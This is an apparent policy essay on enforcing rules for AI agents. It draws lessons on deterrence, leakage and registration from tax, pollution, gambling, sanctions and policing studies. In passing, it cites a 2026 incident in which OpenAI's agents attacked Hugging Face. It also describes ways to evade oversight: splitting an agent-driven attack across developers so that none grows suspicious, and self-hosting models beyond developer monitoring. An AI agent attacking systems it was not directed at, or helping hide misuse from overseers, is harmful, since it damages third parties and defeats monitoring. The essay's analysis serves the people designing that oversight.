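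Blundell's study of air pollution in Florida is especially relevant to severity-first, because the state substantially raised penalties for the worst violators and changed little for other plants. It did so after the EPA found in 2012 that its penalties for these "high priority violators" were too low. Compared with plants in nearby states, Florida's plants as a whole improved their compliance and reduced harmful emissions by about 31%. The gains in compliance ranged from 0.15% to 43.1% across groups of plants. They were largest among the priority violators and among the plants most at risk of becoming priority violators because they had already broken rules.

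Earnhart and Friesen find a much less reassuring pattern among American chemical plants. Using monthly data on 406 large plants from 1996 to 2001, they estimated separately the effects of the number and average size of federal sanctions on other plants in the same state. When sanctions were both frequent and large, increasing either frequency or size reduced pollution, and increasing frequency reduced it more. But when sanctions were small, more frequent sanctions were associated with more pollution. This was true for 70% of the monthly observations, while more frequent sanctions reduced pollution in only 10%. Larger sanctions reduced pollution in 31% and never significantly increased it.

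Earnhart and Friesen suggest that small penalties can create ill will and weaken a manager's own wish to obey the law. Managers may also assume that a regulator with a fixed budget is now busy elsewhere. A company that sees an overseer take its rival to court might likewise expect little scrutiny that year. Dynamic concentration avoids this problem if the overseer announces who it will focus on next.

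These results are fragile, because two other ways of measuring certainty and severity in the same data showed no significant effect. They also seem to conflict with the paper mill study, which covered one of the same pollutants under the same law. Shimshack and Ward looked mainly at whether a state had fined any other mill in the past year, so their result can't separate the effect of more fines from that of larger ones. Together, the studies give an AI overseer more reason to impose occasional serious penalties than frequent trivial ones.

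Tax research suggests that audits can affect other taxpayers more than the people audited. Plumley, Rodriguez and Grana (2024), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, used random audits of American tax returns for 2006 to 2014 to measure how much people misreported. They compared this with the audit rate that similar taxpayers had faced two years earlier. Budget cuts reduced audit rates for most of this period, and misreporting rose as those rates fell. Each dollar spent on audits brought in about $3 directly and another $10 to $13 from people who became more honest. The cuts made between 2009 and 2012 saved $211 million but cost almost $2.2 billion in voluntary tax payments.

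The method depends on changes over time, so something else that changed in those years could explain part of the result. Earlier estimates ranged from two to eleven times the direct effect, and some studies found no consistent effect. Still, the breakdown by income is relevant to a severity-first overseer, because the audits that bring in the most directly aren't necessarily the ones that most influence other people. Audits of people with incomes of $400,000 or more brought in the most directly, at $8.90 per dollar. Audits of those with incomes between $200,000 and $400,000 brought in only $3.10 directly but had the largest effect on others, at $15 to $22 per dollar.

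An overseer can save money by replacing visits with letters, but letters may not deter anyone. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, compared about 3,000 self-employed Americans who had a face-to-face audit of their 2014 returns, and almost 14,000 who had a postal audit, with similar people who had neither. Face-to-face audits increased the tax people later reported by 42% if they began before the next year's return was due, and by 21% if they began afterwards. Postal audits increased it by 26% if they began after that deadline, but reduced it by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second if they began before it. Beer and colleagues could not explain this difference.

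A face-to-face audit costs $6,418 on average and a postal audit $564, so a late postal audit still produces more future tax per dollar. But Beer and colleagues measured only the later behaviour of the people audited. Postal audits may influence other people less, since most people who had one later said they had never been audited, and they are unlikely to have warned their friends about it. A company might forget a routine questionnaire about its agents just as quickly.

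### Across the enforcement boundary

Almost all of this evidence concerns parties that the authority already knew about. The mills and chemical plants had permits and reported their own discharges. The people in Lima owned property and had bank accounts that the district could reach. Plumley and colleagues state that their estimates leave out people who don't file returns, so their data would not show whether the decline in audits changed the number of non-filers.

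Becker's condition suggests why punishing the operators of governable agents may not deter people who use ungovernable ones. Suppose an anonymous trader could make $10,000 by using an agent to manipulate a market. The penalty is $500,000, and the trader thinks the regulator has a 1% chance of identifying the account's owner. The expected penalty is $5,000, so the trader goes ahead. If the regulator then fines a licensed bank, the trader learns that it punishes banks but has no reason to change the 1% estimate. But if the regulator identifies and fines another anonymous trader, the first one might raise the estimate to 3%. The expected penalty would then be $15,000, and the manipulation would no longer be worthwhile.

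So an overseer probably has to catch some outsiders to deter others. The number of agents brought in therefore doesn't capture the full benefit of coverage effort, because each well-publicised case may also discourage people the overseer hasn't found. But the overseer would need to keep catching outsiders, or the estimate would soon drift back to 1%.

Some outsiders resemble the parties in these studies much more than an anonymous trader does. A small company that has neglected to register its agents has an address and could easily imagine being fined next. Plumley and colleagues cite research in which an audit of one firm improved compliance among its suppliers and among other firms that used the same tax preparer. Such a company might likewise hear about an overseer's cases from its accountant or a large customer, whereas someone running a stolen model from a bedroom might hear nothing.

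One experiment did study outsiders, people in Detroit who had failed to file tax returns. Kapon and colleagues list it among studies in which drawing attention to penalties improved compliance, at least for a while. Plumley and colleagues list it among those with mixed or no evidence of an effect on others. An overseer may therefore be able to influence outsiders by contacting them directly, but only if it knows who they are.

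Dynamic concentration can also help with ungovernable agents, since the overseer can use effort freed from governable ones to search for them. It may free less effort than the theory suggests. The district in Lima could see from its own accounts who had paid, but an AI overseer usually has to inspect a company to learn whether it is complying. If 12 of an overseer's 20 staff inspect companies and 8 prosecute them, perfect compliance frees only the 8, who would be lawyers rather than the investigators needed to trace anonymous accounts.

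Deterrence has to work before anyone releases an ownerless agent. Until then, the person setting it up is its principal, and the threat of prosecution might stop them. Punishing that person after the release could discourage others from doing the same, but it would not stop the agent.

An overseer could partly measure whether deterrence spreads by publicising its penalties in randomly chosen industries and not in others. If more companies then registered their agents in the chosen industries, the effect would have spread to companies with unregistered agents. Criminals would never register, so the overseer would also need to compare how many attacks victims reported in each industry.

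## Does stricter oversight drive activity out of reach?

A company that expects a heavier penalty can behave better or move its activity to where the overseer has less power. *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (Goodhart, 2008) describes the second response. Effective regulation usually puts regulated firms at a disadvantage to those just outside the boundary, so business moves across it. Goodhart applies this argument to "narrow banking", a proposal to restrict ordinary banks to very safe assets. Borrowers who wanted riskier loans could still get them from lenders the rule did not cover.

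This movement is the leakage, m, in the earlier model. The 2% used there was invented, and real cases vary widely.

### Measuring leakage

A leakage rate is the increase in an activity outside the enforcement boundary divided by the decrease inside it. If stricter rules remove 100 harmful transactions from a supervised market and 40 of them reappear elsewhere, the leakage rate is 40%.

Oil shipping gives a real example. In December 2022 the European Union banned most seaborne imports of Russian crude. It also joined the G7 in setting a price cap, which let European ships and insurers handle Russian crude for other buyers only at $60 a barrel or less. gCaptain's *Russia Is Increasingly Using Its Own Tankers to Beat EU Sanctions* reports that European-owned tankers had carried about half of the cargoes from Russia's main western ports, and that their share then fell to about 30%. The share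 on Russian vessels rose from 22% to 35%. Russian ships gained 13 of the roughly 20 percentage points that European ships lost, a leakage rate of about 65%.

The other 7 points went to ships from other countries or with unknown owners. Adding them would bring the rate to 100%, but that number would be meaningless, because any share that European ships lose must go to non-European ships, even if half the trade has stopped. A proper calculation needs barrels instead of percentages. The 65% still shows how much of the lost share went to the ships that the EU had the least power over.

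A leakage rate below 100% doesn't guarantee that harm has fallen. Suppose a rule removes 100 harmful acts inside and 65 reappear outside. If they are just as harmful there, the rule has prevented 35 acts' worth of harm. If each is twice as harmful outside, total harm has risen by 30. Leaving aside any improvement among those who stay, the rule reduces harm only when

leakage rate × (harm per act outside ÷ harm per act inside) < 1

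Tankers outside the Western system are probably more dangerous per voyage. PISM, a Polish research institute, describes about 700 ageing ships that often sail without proper insurance, hide their locations and transfer oil at sea to disguise its origin.

### Mortgages

The best evidence on why activity moves comes from American home loans. Shadow banks are lenders that do not take deposits and so escape many of the rules for banks. *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) reports that their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Banks faced new burdens in those years, including higher capital requirements, lawsuits over mortgages and a change of supervisor. The paper compares local markets where these burdens were heavier with those where they were lighter. Banks retreated where they faced more constraints,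 and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

In the 2017 version of the paper, a model of the market attributes roughly 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. The 60% is a share of shadow banks' growth, so it differs from a leakage rate, which is the share of banks' lost business that moved to shadow banks. Suppose regulation reduced banks' lending by $100 billion and shadow banks grew by $120 billion. If 60% of that growth, or $72 billion, was due to regulation, the leakage rate would be 72%.

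Shadow banks also have names, offices and state licences, so a legislature that disliked the result could extend the rules to them more easily than to an anonymous operator. Seru (2019), one of the paper's co-authors, concludes that any analysis of a banking policy has to cover its effects on both banks and shadow banks. Similarly, an AI overseer that measured only the conduct of registered agents would miss its policy's effects on unregistered ones.

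### Online gambling in the Netherlands

Dutch gambling is a closer match to AI, because unlicensed operators are hard for regulators to find but customers can reach them in seconds. On 1 October 2024, the Netherlands tightened its rules for licensed gambling sites. A player who wanted a monthly deposit limit above €350 had to contact the site. Once a player's net deposits passed €700 in a month, the site was supposed to block further deposits unless the player could afford the losses. Both limits were lower for young adults.

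Inside the licensed market, the rules did what the government wanted. The regulator's evaluation, *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (Kansspelautoriteit, 2026), found that the average monthly loss per account fell from €116 to €81. The share of the sites' revenue that came from accounts losing more than €1,000 in a month fell from 74% to 21%. In May 2025, licensed revenue was 16% lower than in the last month before the rules took effect.

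Some of that money may have moved to illegal sites. Monthly Google searches for the 100 largest illegal sites rose 23%, from an average of 765,000 to 941,000. The Kansspelautoriteit (2026) suggested that players who found the new rules restrictive may have gone to illegal sites, where they have much less protection. Yet 93% of players still visited only legal sites in early 2025, a share not significantly lower than before.

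These findings are compatible if the players who left were the ones who gambled most. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026), the regulator's spring report, estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 500,000 people a month used legal sites and 50,000 used illegal ones, with 20,000 in both groups. Legal sites had 91% or 95% of players, depending on how the regulator counted people who used both, but only 53% of the money. They took €602 million in those six months, so illegal sites would have taken about €534 million. That is about €200 a month for each user of legal sites and almost €1,800 for each user of illegal ones.

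The ratio is far less certain than it looks. The player numbers come from a panel with about 300 online gamblers, so around 30 people represent everyone who uses an illegal site. The money figure is based on Google searches. The regulator removed three illegal sites from that data because their search numbers were so implausible that it suspected the sites of manipulating them. If it had kept those sites, the illegal market would have appeared to quadruple within a few months and then halve.

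The regulator's latest figures further weaken the case for leakage. Evans (2026), in *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue*, reports that the legal share of revenue was 59% in 2025, up from 54% in 2024. The spring report had put it at 56% in the first half of 2025 and 53% in the second. For the same licensed revenue, the spring percentages imply that illegal sites took about €1 billion in 2025, and the new 59% implies about €835 million. The difference probably reflects changes in the regulator's method, which it says it constantly revises. In a letter to parliament that appears in 1848.nl's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen najaar 2026 en Deelname aan kansspelen in Caribisch Nederland* (2026), the government says that the general picture has not changed and that the licensed market is stabilising.

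If the autumn figures are right, the legal share rose in the first full year of the stricter rules. Some heavy gamblers could still have moved to illegal sites, but the evidence doesn't justify saying that the rules caused a large net shift. The Dutch regulator still can't say with confidence which way the illegal share moved, and an AI overseer would start with much less than the regulator's device-tracking software, detailed records from every licensed site and market that takes hundreds of millions of euros.

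A tax increase a few months later raises the same problem. The Netherlands raised its gambling tax from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025, and again in 2026. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026), an evaluation of the increases, estimates that the first would have raised another €116 million in 2025 if nobody had changed their behaviour, but that a smaller tax base cost the government €33 million of that, or 28%. It forecasts a 39% loss for 2026. These percentages are roughly an upper limit on leakage, because some people will have gambled less without going elsewhere, and the regulator was also enforcing the player limits more strictly at the time. According to the data available in June, the legal share had already started to fall before the tax rose.

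The regulator thinks some players got around the limits without leaving the legal market, by opening more accounts. The limits apply to each account, and the average number of legal sites a player used rose from 2.8 in the second half of 2024 to 3.2 a year later. A person using AI agents for an attack could similarly split the work between several developers' services, so that no developer saw enough of it to become suspicious. This is easier to fix than leakage, because the overseer has power over all the companies involved and can require them to compare records.

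### The shadow fleet

The tanker case shows how large leakage can become when the outsiders have a powerful customer. New Strategy Center's *The Shape of Putin’s Shadows* (2026) counts just over 100 ships in Russia's "shadow fleet" at the start of 2022 and more than 400 by mid-2023. The fleet began to expand in 2022, when traders could already see sanctions coming, and grew particularly fast after the embargo and price cap took effect.

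By May 2026 these ships carried 70% of Russia's seaborne crude oil and 27% of its oil products, according to the *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics. The tracker counts a tanker as part of the fleet if its ownership, management and flag have no links to the G7 countries and their allies, and it lacks insurance from the main international group of insurers. Other definitions produce very different totals. PISM's figure is about 700 ships, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine tracks 1100+ tankers in Russia’s shadow fleet* reports that Ukrainian intelligence counted over 1,100. KSE Institute's data on insurance imply that only about 180 were at work in a given month. An overseer's count of the agents that had left its jurisdiction would vary in a similar way, depending on whether it included all agents that could operate outside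 or only those operating there.

Western governments know which tankers carry most of the shadow fleet's oil. In June 2026, tankers already on the EU's sanctions list carried 89% of that oil and 48% of all Russian seaborne oil exports, according to KSE Institute. Listing a ship makes it harder to use, but the EU can't order it into port. Similarly, the Dutch gambling regulator hardly ever collects fines from illegal operators, according to its chairman (Tupikova, 2026, *KSA Works on an EU White List With Google and Holds Fines*). Both overseers can detect the activity and often name someone responsible, but they lack authority over those they name.

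The movement can reverse. Shipowners who had left the Russian oil trade because of the price cap returned when it no longer stopped them. In July 2026 the share of Russian crude on tankers linked to the G7 rose to its highest level in a year, as Lin (2026) reports for S&P Global. The price of Urals, Russia's main export grade, had fallen below the EU and American caps early in the month, so Western ships could carry it legally. Greek operators made their largest shipments in three years.

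Pressure on outsiders can also drive them elsewhere. After the United States and the EU began boarding and detaining shadow tankers, many registered under the Russian flag. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, reports that this trend later slowed, perhaps because Russia did not want to take on the whole fleet and its liabilities. A Russian-flagged tanker is harder for Western navies to stop, but Russia must answer for it if it spills oil. A country that sheltered AI agents pursued by other governments would take on a similar responsibility, and those governments would at least know whom to negotiate with.

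### Carbon, drunk drivers and street crime

Leakage is often much smaller. Climate economists worry that if Europe makes its steelmakers pay for their carbon emissions, steel production will move to countries that don't. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combined the results of 25 modelling studies. The average leakage rate was 14%, meaning that for every 100 tonnes cut at home, emissions abroad rose by 14 tonnes. Emissions abroad would have to be about seven times as harmful per tonne to cancel the benefit, but a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.

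Records of what companies actually did are even more reassuring. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence that multinationals had shifted emissions out of Europe in response to its carbon market. But Europe had given heavy industry many of its emission permits for free, partly to prevent such shifts. The result shows that a mild burden caused little leakage, though a full carbon price might cause more.

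In 2026, Europe began to replace the free permits with a border charge on imports such as steel and cement, based on the carbon emitted in making them. In Branger and Quirion's data, such charges reduced the average leakage rate from 14% to 6%. The charge removes much of the advantage of producing abroad when the goods are sold in Europe, but not when they are sold elsewhere. An AI overseer would need a similar way to place the same burdens on agents from outside its jurisdiction when they deal with people inside it.

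*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with night-time checkpoints for drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Some police stations always used the location where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers, and others rotated among three locations. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, because drivers learned where they were and took another road.

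An overseer should publicise its targets when leaving is hard and keep them uncertain when leaving is easy. In the example for dynamic concentration, where an overseer announces exactly whom it will pursue next, companies had no easy way to leave the group, whereas drivers could avoid a fixed checkpoint by turning left.

*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment, run with the city of Bogotá, that randomly assigned 1,919 streets to doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as street lighting, both or neither. Crime on the treated streets fell modestly, if at all, and some of it, especially property crime, moved to nearby streets. But there was suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell across the whole city. Blattman and colleagues think crimes of passion may be easier to deter than crimes of calculation. A thief can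 avoid the police by stealing on another street, while someone prevented from stabbing a person in an argument doesn't usually look for another argument elsewhere.

The distinction matters for AI because the best-known incidents of 2026 were accidents. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, so if an overseer had forced it to contain them properly, it would have had no reason to arrange the same attack elsewhere. It might move its tests to a more lenient country to avoid the cost of containment, but it would then have to move or duplicate staff, computers and security. Fraud is more like phone theft, because a fraudster blocked by one developer still wants the money and will look for another way to get it.

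### What makes people leave

These cases suggest that four things affect leakage: the cost of leaving, the quality of what is available outside, the predictability of enforcement, and what insiders lose by leaving. They can be combined in one condition. A person or company leaves when

b > c + q + v + p × s

where b is the yearly cost of staying under oversight, c is the cost of moving and operating outside, q is the loss from using a worse substitute, v is the value of the customers and other benefits available only to insiders, and p × s is the expected penalty for operating outside. Predictability matters through p, because an operator who knows where the overseer never looks can choose a place where p is zero.

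For Dutch gamblers, almost everything on the right-hand side is small. Moving costs nothing, the games are similar and the regulator pursues operators. Heavy players may even see the loss of protection as an advantage, which would make v negative. For shipowners, c was large because someone had to buy hundreds of tankers, but b was larger while Russian oil sold above the cap. For a steelmaker, c includes the cost of a new steelworks. Buchak and colleagues found that home borrowers who left the banks for online shadow lenders paid a premium of 14–16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan. The lenders seemed to offer a more convenient service, so q was negative.

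For someone who uses AI agents, the easiest way to avoid oversight is usually to self-host an open-weight model, which means running it on their own computer. A developer such as OpenAI can watch how customers use its models, check their identity and close their accounts, but it can do none of this to someone who self-hosts. The table applies the condition to three operators, with invented yearly figures.

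| | Bank | Small software company | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of staying under oversight (b) | $2 million | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Moving and running its own computers (c) | $500,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Loss from using a weaker model (q) | $1 million | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Business lost by leaving (v) | $50 million | $30,000 | $0 |
| Expected penalty outside (p × s) | $5 million | $2,000 | $500 |
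| Total cost of leaving | $56.5 million | $57,000 | $25,500 |
| Decision | Stays | Stays | Leaves |

The software company and the fraudster have the same oversight costs and the same technology. The company stays mainly because its customers want a supplier they can identify, and the fraudster has no such customers. If stricter rules raised the cost of oversight to $60,000, the company would leave too.

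**The cost of escaping oversight** depends on the size of the model. A small model runs on an ordinary laptop, while the largest need specialised hardware that few individuals own. An operator can rent that hardware from a cloud company, but the company then knows who is paying and can turn the machines off. Escaping completely means running the agent without such a company, which is cheap for simple agents but still expensive for the most capable ones, especially for anyone who wants to run hundreds at once.

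**The quality of the substitute** is high and still improving. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best public ones, and how much a user loses by switching depends on the task. A company that uses agents to sort invoices may lose nothing, because last year's model could already do the job. Someone searching for unknown software flaws would lose much more. So q is highest for some of the most dangerous uses. Some users would prefer their own copy even if there were no oversight to avoid, because their data stays on their own machines and nobody can change the model without warning.

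Monitoring is currently predictable, which makes it easier to avoid. If it all happens at a few large developers, everyone knows that a self-hosted model escapes it. The lesson from Rajasthan is to rotate monitoring among several places where agents might appear, such as cloud companies, online marketplaces and the offices of businesses that use agents. But the police there could reach all three of their locations. Overseers can't check a computer in a private house that they don't know about, so rotation makes leaving the large developers less attractive only for agents that still need to appear somewhere overseers can look.

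**What insiders lose by leaving** varies more than anything else in the table. A software company, for example, could lose insurance, technical support and corporate customers. Overseers can make operating outside oversight less profitable through trade measures and rules about whom insiders may deal with.

Leakage also depends on who has the legal duty. If a rule applies only to developers, every user who self-hosts escapes it. If it applies to whoever uses the agent, a user that regulators can locate, such as a hospital, is still bound when it self-hosts, and only those who can also hide their identity escape. Placing duties on users as well as developers should therefore reduce leakage among ordinary businesses, though it would do little about fraudsters.

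### Is it already happening?

There is no direct evidence yet that stricter oversight has caused developers or users to switch to self-hosted models. Nobody has published a leakage rate for AI agents, and growing use of open-weight models would not be enough to establish one, because people also choose those models for being cheap, private or easy to modify. Technology alone accounted for roughly 30% of the growth of shadow banks, and its share could be much higher for AI, where products change every few months.

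A researcher could borrow Buchak and colleagues' method and look for rules that affected some people more than others. For example, if European companies moved to self-hosted models after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and did so faster than similar companies in countries with no new rules, oversight would be a plausible cause. A developer that planned to introduce identity checks could produce better evidence by starting in randomly chosen regions and counting how many accounts closed. It would still need to find out where those customers went, because they may have moved to a rival, downloaded a model or stopped using agents.

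The count should also be weighted by risk. Suppose 1% of customers leave after an identity check. The overseer has lost little if they resemble everyone else, but they may include most of the people who were using agents to break into other computers. In that case the developer's own records will show a large fall in misuse, and a severity-first overseer might report a success. Reports from victims would show whether the attacks had stopped or had only become harder to trace.

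Until someone collects such data, an overseer has to judge m from what each group could gain and lose. An overseer can put a lot of pressure on banks, hospitals and the leading AI laboratories before many of them leave. Individuals running simple agents are more like Dutch gamblers, who can change sites in a minute. An overseer should keep b low for these individuals by asking little of them, and save its more demanding rules for agents that need expensive hardware or an identifiable owner.

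## What does it take to bring outsiders under the rules?

Bringing an outsider under the rules reduces harm only if the outsider registers and follows the rules, and the rules work. The earlier budget model combined these steps by assuming that an agent became as safe as those already under the rules as soon as it joined them. In the model's strict market, bringing in 30 agents prevented 240 units of harm. If all 30 registered but only 10 changed their conduct, that would prevent only 80 units.

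Tax offices and business registries have spent decades trying to bring outsiders in, and their records often show how far each step got.

### How much tax outsiders owe

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, calls tax that people owe but don't pay on time the "gross tax gap". IRS (2024) projected a gap of $696 billion for 2022. Of this, $539 billion came from people who filed on time but declared too little tax, $94 billion from people who declared tax but didn't pay it on time, and only $63 billion from people who didn't file on time.

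On these figures, insiders who under-report cost the government more than eight times as much as outsiders. This seems to favour severity-first, though the figures don't show how much of the missing money another day of enforcement work would recover. The projection is also weak for the outsiders who are hardest to detect, because it relies largely on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS lacks the data to account fully for illegal activities, foreign activities and digital assets.

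Researchers need records from someone else to estimate what non-filers owe. Erard, Langetieg and colleagues (2020), in *Ghosts in the Income Tax Machinery*, start with the forms that employers, banks and others send to the IRS about payments they have made. They pick out everyone who appears on these forms but not on any tax return. They add estimated self-employment income for some of these people, and use Social Security records to find their ages and match them with likely spouses and dependants. They then work out who had enough income to be required to file, calculate the tax, and subtract what employers had already withheld.

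Between 2001 and 2013, 10–12% of people who had to file a tax return missed the deadline, and 6.5–8% never filed. For 2011 to 2013, late filers and people who never filed together owed an average of $37.4 billion a year. Late filers owed about $12.1 billion of this and eventually paid much of it. People who never filed owed the other $25.3 billion, most of which will probably stay unpaid.

This count misses anyone who is paid only in cash and appears on no form. An AI overseer could make a similar estimate by comparing its register with the customer lists of cloud companies and model developers. The overseer would find a business that had neglected to register its agents, but not a person running an open-weight model on a home computer.

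The debt is very unevenly spread. Erard and colleagues find that the tenth of non-filers with the largest balances owed 63.7% of the total for 2010. The Washington Times (2020) reports on an audit that found high-income non-filers owed an estimated $45.7 billion over three years, and 100 of them owed nearly $10 billion. But people who filed late for 2010 were, as a group, due a refund of $6.4 billion. A tax office that measured its success only by how many non-filers it brought in would count someone owed a refund the same as someone who owed $100 million.

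### What letters to non-filers achieved

In February 2024 the IRS began writing to people with high incomes who had not filed tax returns. IRS's *What to expect after receiving a non-filer compliance alert notice* (2024) describes more than 125,000 cases, including over 25,000 involving incomes above $1 million. Six months later, IRS (2024) announced that nearly 21,000 of these people had filed, which had led to $172 million in payments, or about $8,200 per filer.

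The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, later examined 111,566 of the cases. TIGTA's *Agencywide Coordination Could Enhance the IRS's Approach to Nonfilers* (2026) found that by June 2025, 27% had led to a return or to the IRS assessing the tax itself. The additional tax due was $924.2 million, or about $30,700 per successful case. This figure measures tax owed rather than tax paid. There was no comparison group, so some people might have filed without a letter.

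Another 38,824 cases had stalled after the first letter. By the IRS's formula, about $15.7 billion in tax was at stake, but TIGTA estimated that moving the cases along would produce about $321 million in tax due, roughly 2% of that. The formula ignores deductions and credits, and most people who get a letter don't file. An AI overseer could similarly overestimate the benefit of a registration drive by a factor of almost 50 if it valued the drive by the harm outsiders appeared to be causing.

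The cases stalled because managers worried that they wouldn't have enough staff to deal with the replies. They asked for a delay in March 2024, and the hold lasted two years. An overseer that hires people to look for unregistered agents also needs people to deal with the agents' owners.

Nobody knows what the letters cost, because IRS staff use one code to record time spent on both missing returns and unpaid bills. TIGTA found that the agency couldn't separate the results of its non-filer programmes either. Boning and colleagues could calculate what audits of high earners bring in per dollar, but without an equivalent figure for the letters, the IRS can't tell whether to spend its next dollar on high earners who file or on those who don't. An AI overseer could easily avoid this problem by recording time spent on outsiders separately from the start.

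Visits may work better than letters, at least with well-chosen targets. TIGTA's *Revenue Officer Compliance Sweeps of High-Income Nonfilers Were Impactful* (2025) studied campaigns in which tax officers concentrated on high-priority cases, often travelling to places with few officers of their own. Over two years, the officers worked 2,347 cases of high-income non-filing and collected $18.5 million, about $7,900 per case. They collected 30% to 68% more per unfiled return than officers doing ordinary work on similar people. TIGTA thinks better case selection may explain the difference. Selection could have been better still, since the campaigns covered 224 cases in Chicago but only 32 in New York, which had more than three times as many high-income non-filers.

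The IRS usually deals with insiders first, partly because of how the law is written. It must notify people of an unpaid bill and has ten years to collect it, but it can pursue a missing return at any time. In the 2023 fiscal year, while the non-filer programme was paused, the IRS sent 71 first notices about missing returns and 16.1 million about unpaid bills. The number of potential non-filers it identified rose from 8.8 million for 2015 to 14.7 million for 2022, partly because the pandemic payments that had encouraged people to file had ended.

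The same thing could easily happen with AI agents. If a law gave an overseer 30 days to respond to each incident report from a registered company, and set no deadline for finding unregistered ones, the overseer would probably end up with a severity-first policy that nobody had chosen.

### Whether newcomers stay

Erard and Ho's theory of "ghosts", people who don't file tax returns, suggested that those who entered the system might stay in it. Later evidence is less encouraging. Erard and colleagues find that someone who filed last year is about 45 percentage points more likely to file this year, but that may be mostly because some people are conscientious every year, rather than because filing once leads people to keep filing.

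A temporary payment gives a better test. In 2008 the American government offered a rebate of up to $600 per person to people who filed a return for 2007. The filing rate rose by 1.64 percentage points, fell by 0.76 points the next year, and then dropped more steeply over the following two. J-PAL summarises two randomised trials with low-income Americans in which a single reminder also increased filing, but the effect did not last into the next tax year.

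An AI overseer that waived its fees for a year might see a surge of registrations, then a surge of lapses. It should count the cost of keeping agents registered as well as signing them up.

### Brochures, free registration and inspectors in Brazil

Governments often assume that businesses stay unregistered because registering is difficult or expensive. de Andrade, Bruhn and McKenzie (2013), in *A Helping Hand or the Long Arm of the Law?*, tested this in the Brazilian city of Belo Horizonte, where about 72% of businesses were unregistered. They worked with the state government and assigned businesses at random to different treatments:

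- 331 were to receive a brochure explaining how to register, and its advantages.
- 328 were to receive the brochure, free registration and a free accountant for a year.
- 577 were to receive a visit from a municipal inspector, who could fine or close a business without a licence.
- 593 had a neighbour on the inspectors' list but were not on it themselves.

The brochure had no significant effect on registration. The free offer was worth up to about $2,000, but only one business used it to register with a free accountant. Businesses that received the offer became about 3 percentage points less likely to register in any form. De Andrade and colleagues suggest that the offer drew attention to the need for an accountant, when many of these businesses could have used a simpler scheme that didn't require one.

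Businesses that accepted the offer would also still have to pay most of the cost of being registered. Taxes and fees would take about 5% of annual income for a typical business in the sample, and the total was about 27% for a somewhat larger one that needed an accountant. An AI registry with a short, free form could likewise attract few people if registration meant paying for logging, testing and insurance every year.

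Inspections increased registration, but by much less than officials had predicted. Officials expected 25% of the businesses on the inspectors' list to register. Registration rose by 2–4 percentage points, or 11 to 22 of the 577 businesses. Many of the listed businesses were closed, couldn't be found or already had a licence. The increase of 21–27 percentage points mentioned earlier is an estimate for businesses that received a visit only because of the experiment. An overseer planning a registration drive should budget using the 2–4 point figure, since it accounts for wasted trips.

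Nearly all the extra registrations were only for a municipal licence, which suggests these businesses were already partly registered. Having an inspected neighbour made no difference. A third of owners never discussed business with other owners, and most hadn't noticed any inspections nearby. This supports the earlier doubt about whether penalties influence outsiders who don't hear about them.

An inspection cost about $32. De Andrade and colleagues calculate that each extra registration cost about $130 if they count only visits that wouldn't have happened anyway, and between $570 and $1,130 if they count every visit. A newly registered business might owe about $570 a year in tax, assuming it declared half its revenue, so the inspections would pay for themselves within a year or two. But that calculation applies tax rates to typical revenue, so it assumes the second step, compliance.

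### What registration bought in Benin

*Can Enhancing the Benefits of Formalization Induce Informal Firms to Become Formal?* (Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 3,596 unregistered businesses in Benin, after the government introduced a new legal status for small firms. Registration was free and took one day. About a third of the businesses received no extra help, and only 2% of these registered over two years. The others received one of three packages. The costs in the table come from McKenzie's account of the study for the World Bank.

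| Help offered | Businesses | Increase in registration | Cost per extra registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visit, and help with the forms | 301 | 9.6 points | $1,237 |
| The same, plus training and help with a bank account | 899 | 13.0 points | $2,217 |
| All of this, plus help in dealing with the tax office | 1,199 | 16.3 points | $1,678 |

Even the full package left more than 80% of businesses unregistered. The average business in the study made $79 a month in profit, so the cheapest extra registration cost nearly 16 months' profit. The businesses that registered didn't see significant gains in sales, profits or customers, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate gains. They did report less harassment over taxes.

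They also paid about $32 less in tax than they would have otherwise, because the government exempted new entrants for their first year. It accepted this in the hope that some would grow and pay more later. But if it had looked only at the number of registrations, the policy would have seemed a clear success even though revenue from these businesses was falling.

Even before the experiment, registration and tax compliance did not always go together. About 55% of the unregistered businesses had paid some tax the previous year, and about 16% of registered businesses in the same area had paid none. Similarly, some unregistered AI agents probably have careful owners who already limit what the agents can do. Registering those agents would improve coverage but change their behavior little.

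### Registers full of inactive names

The political economist Mick Moore has criticised African tax offices for a "registration obsession". They keep signing up small businesses and poorer people, although experience suggests that few will ever pay. ICTD (2023), a brief from the International Centre for Tax and Development, explains that many national registers are inaccurate and that many contain large numbers of inactive taxpayers. Some of these taxpayers file nothing, and others file returns showing that they owe nothing.

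Moore (2023), in *Tax Obsessions*, argues that registration drives continue because they make officials appear to be working hard to raise revenue. Blaming small unregistered traders for the shortage of money also diverts attention from the failure to tax wealthy people and large companies properly. Gallien, in *Catch Them If You Can*, points to growing evidence that the drives raise little revenue and fall disproportionately on people with lower incomes.

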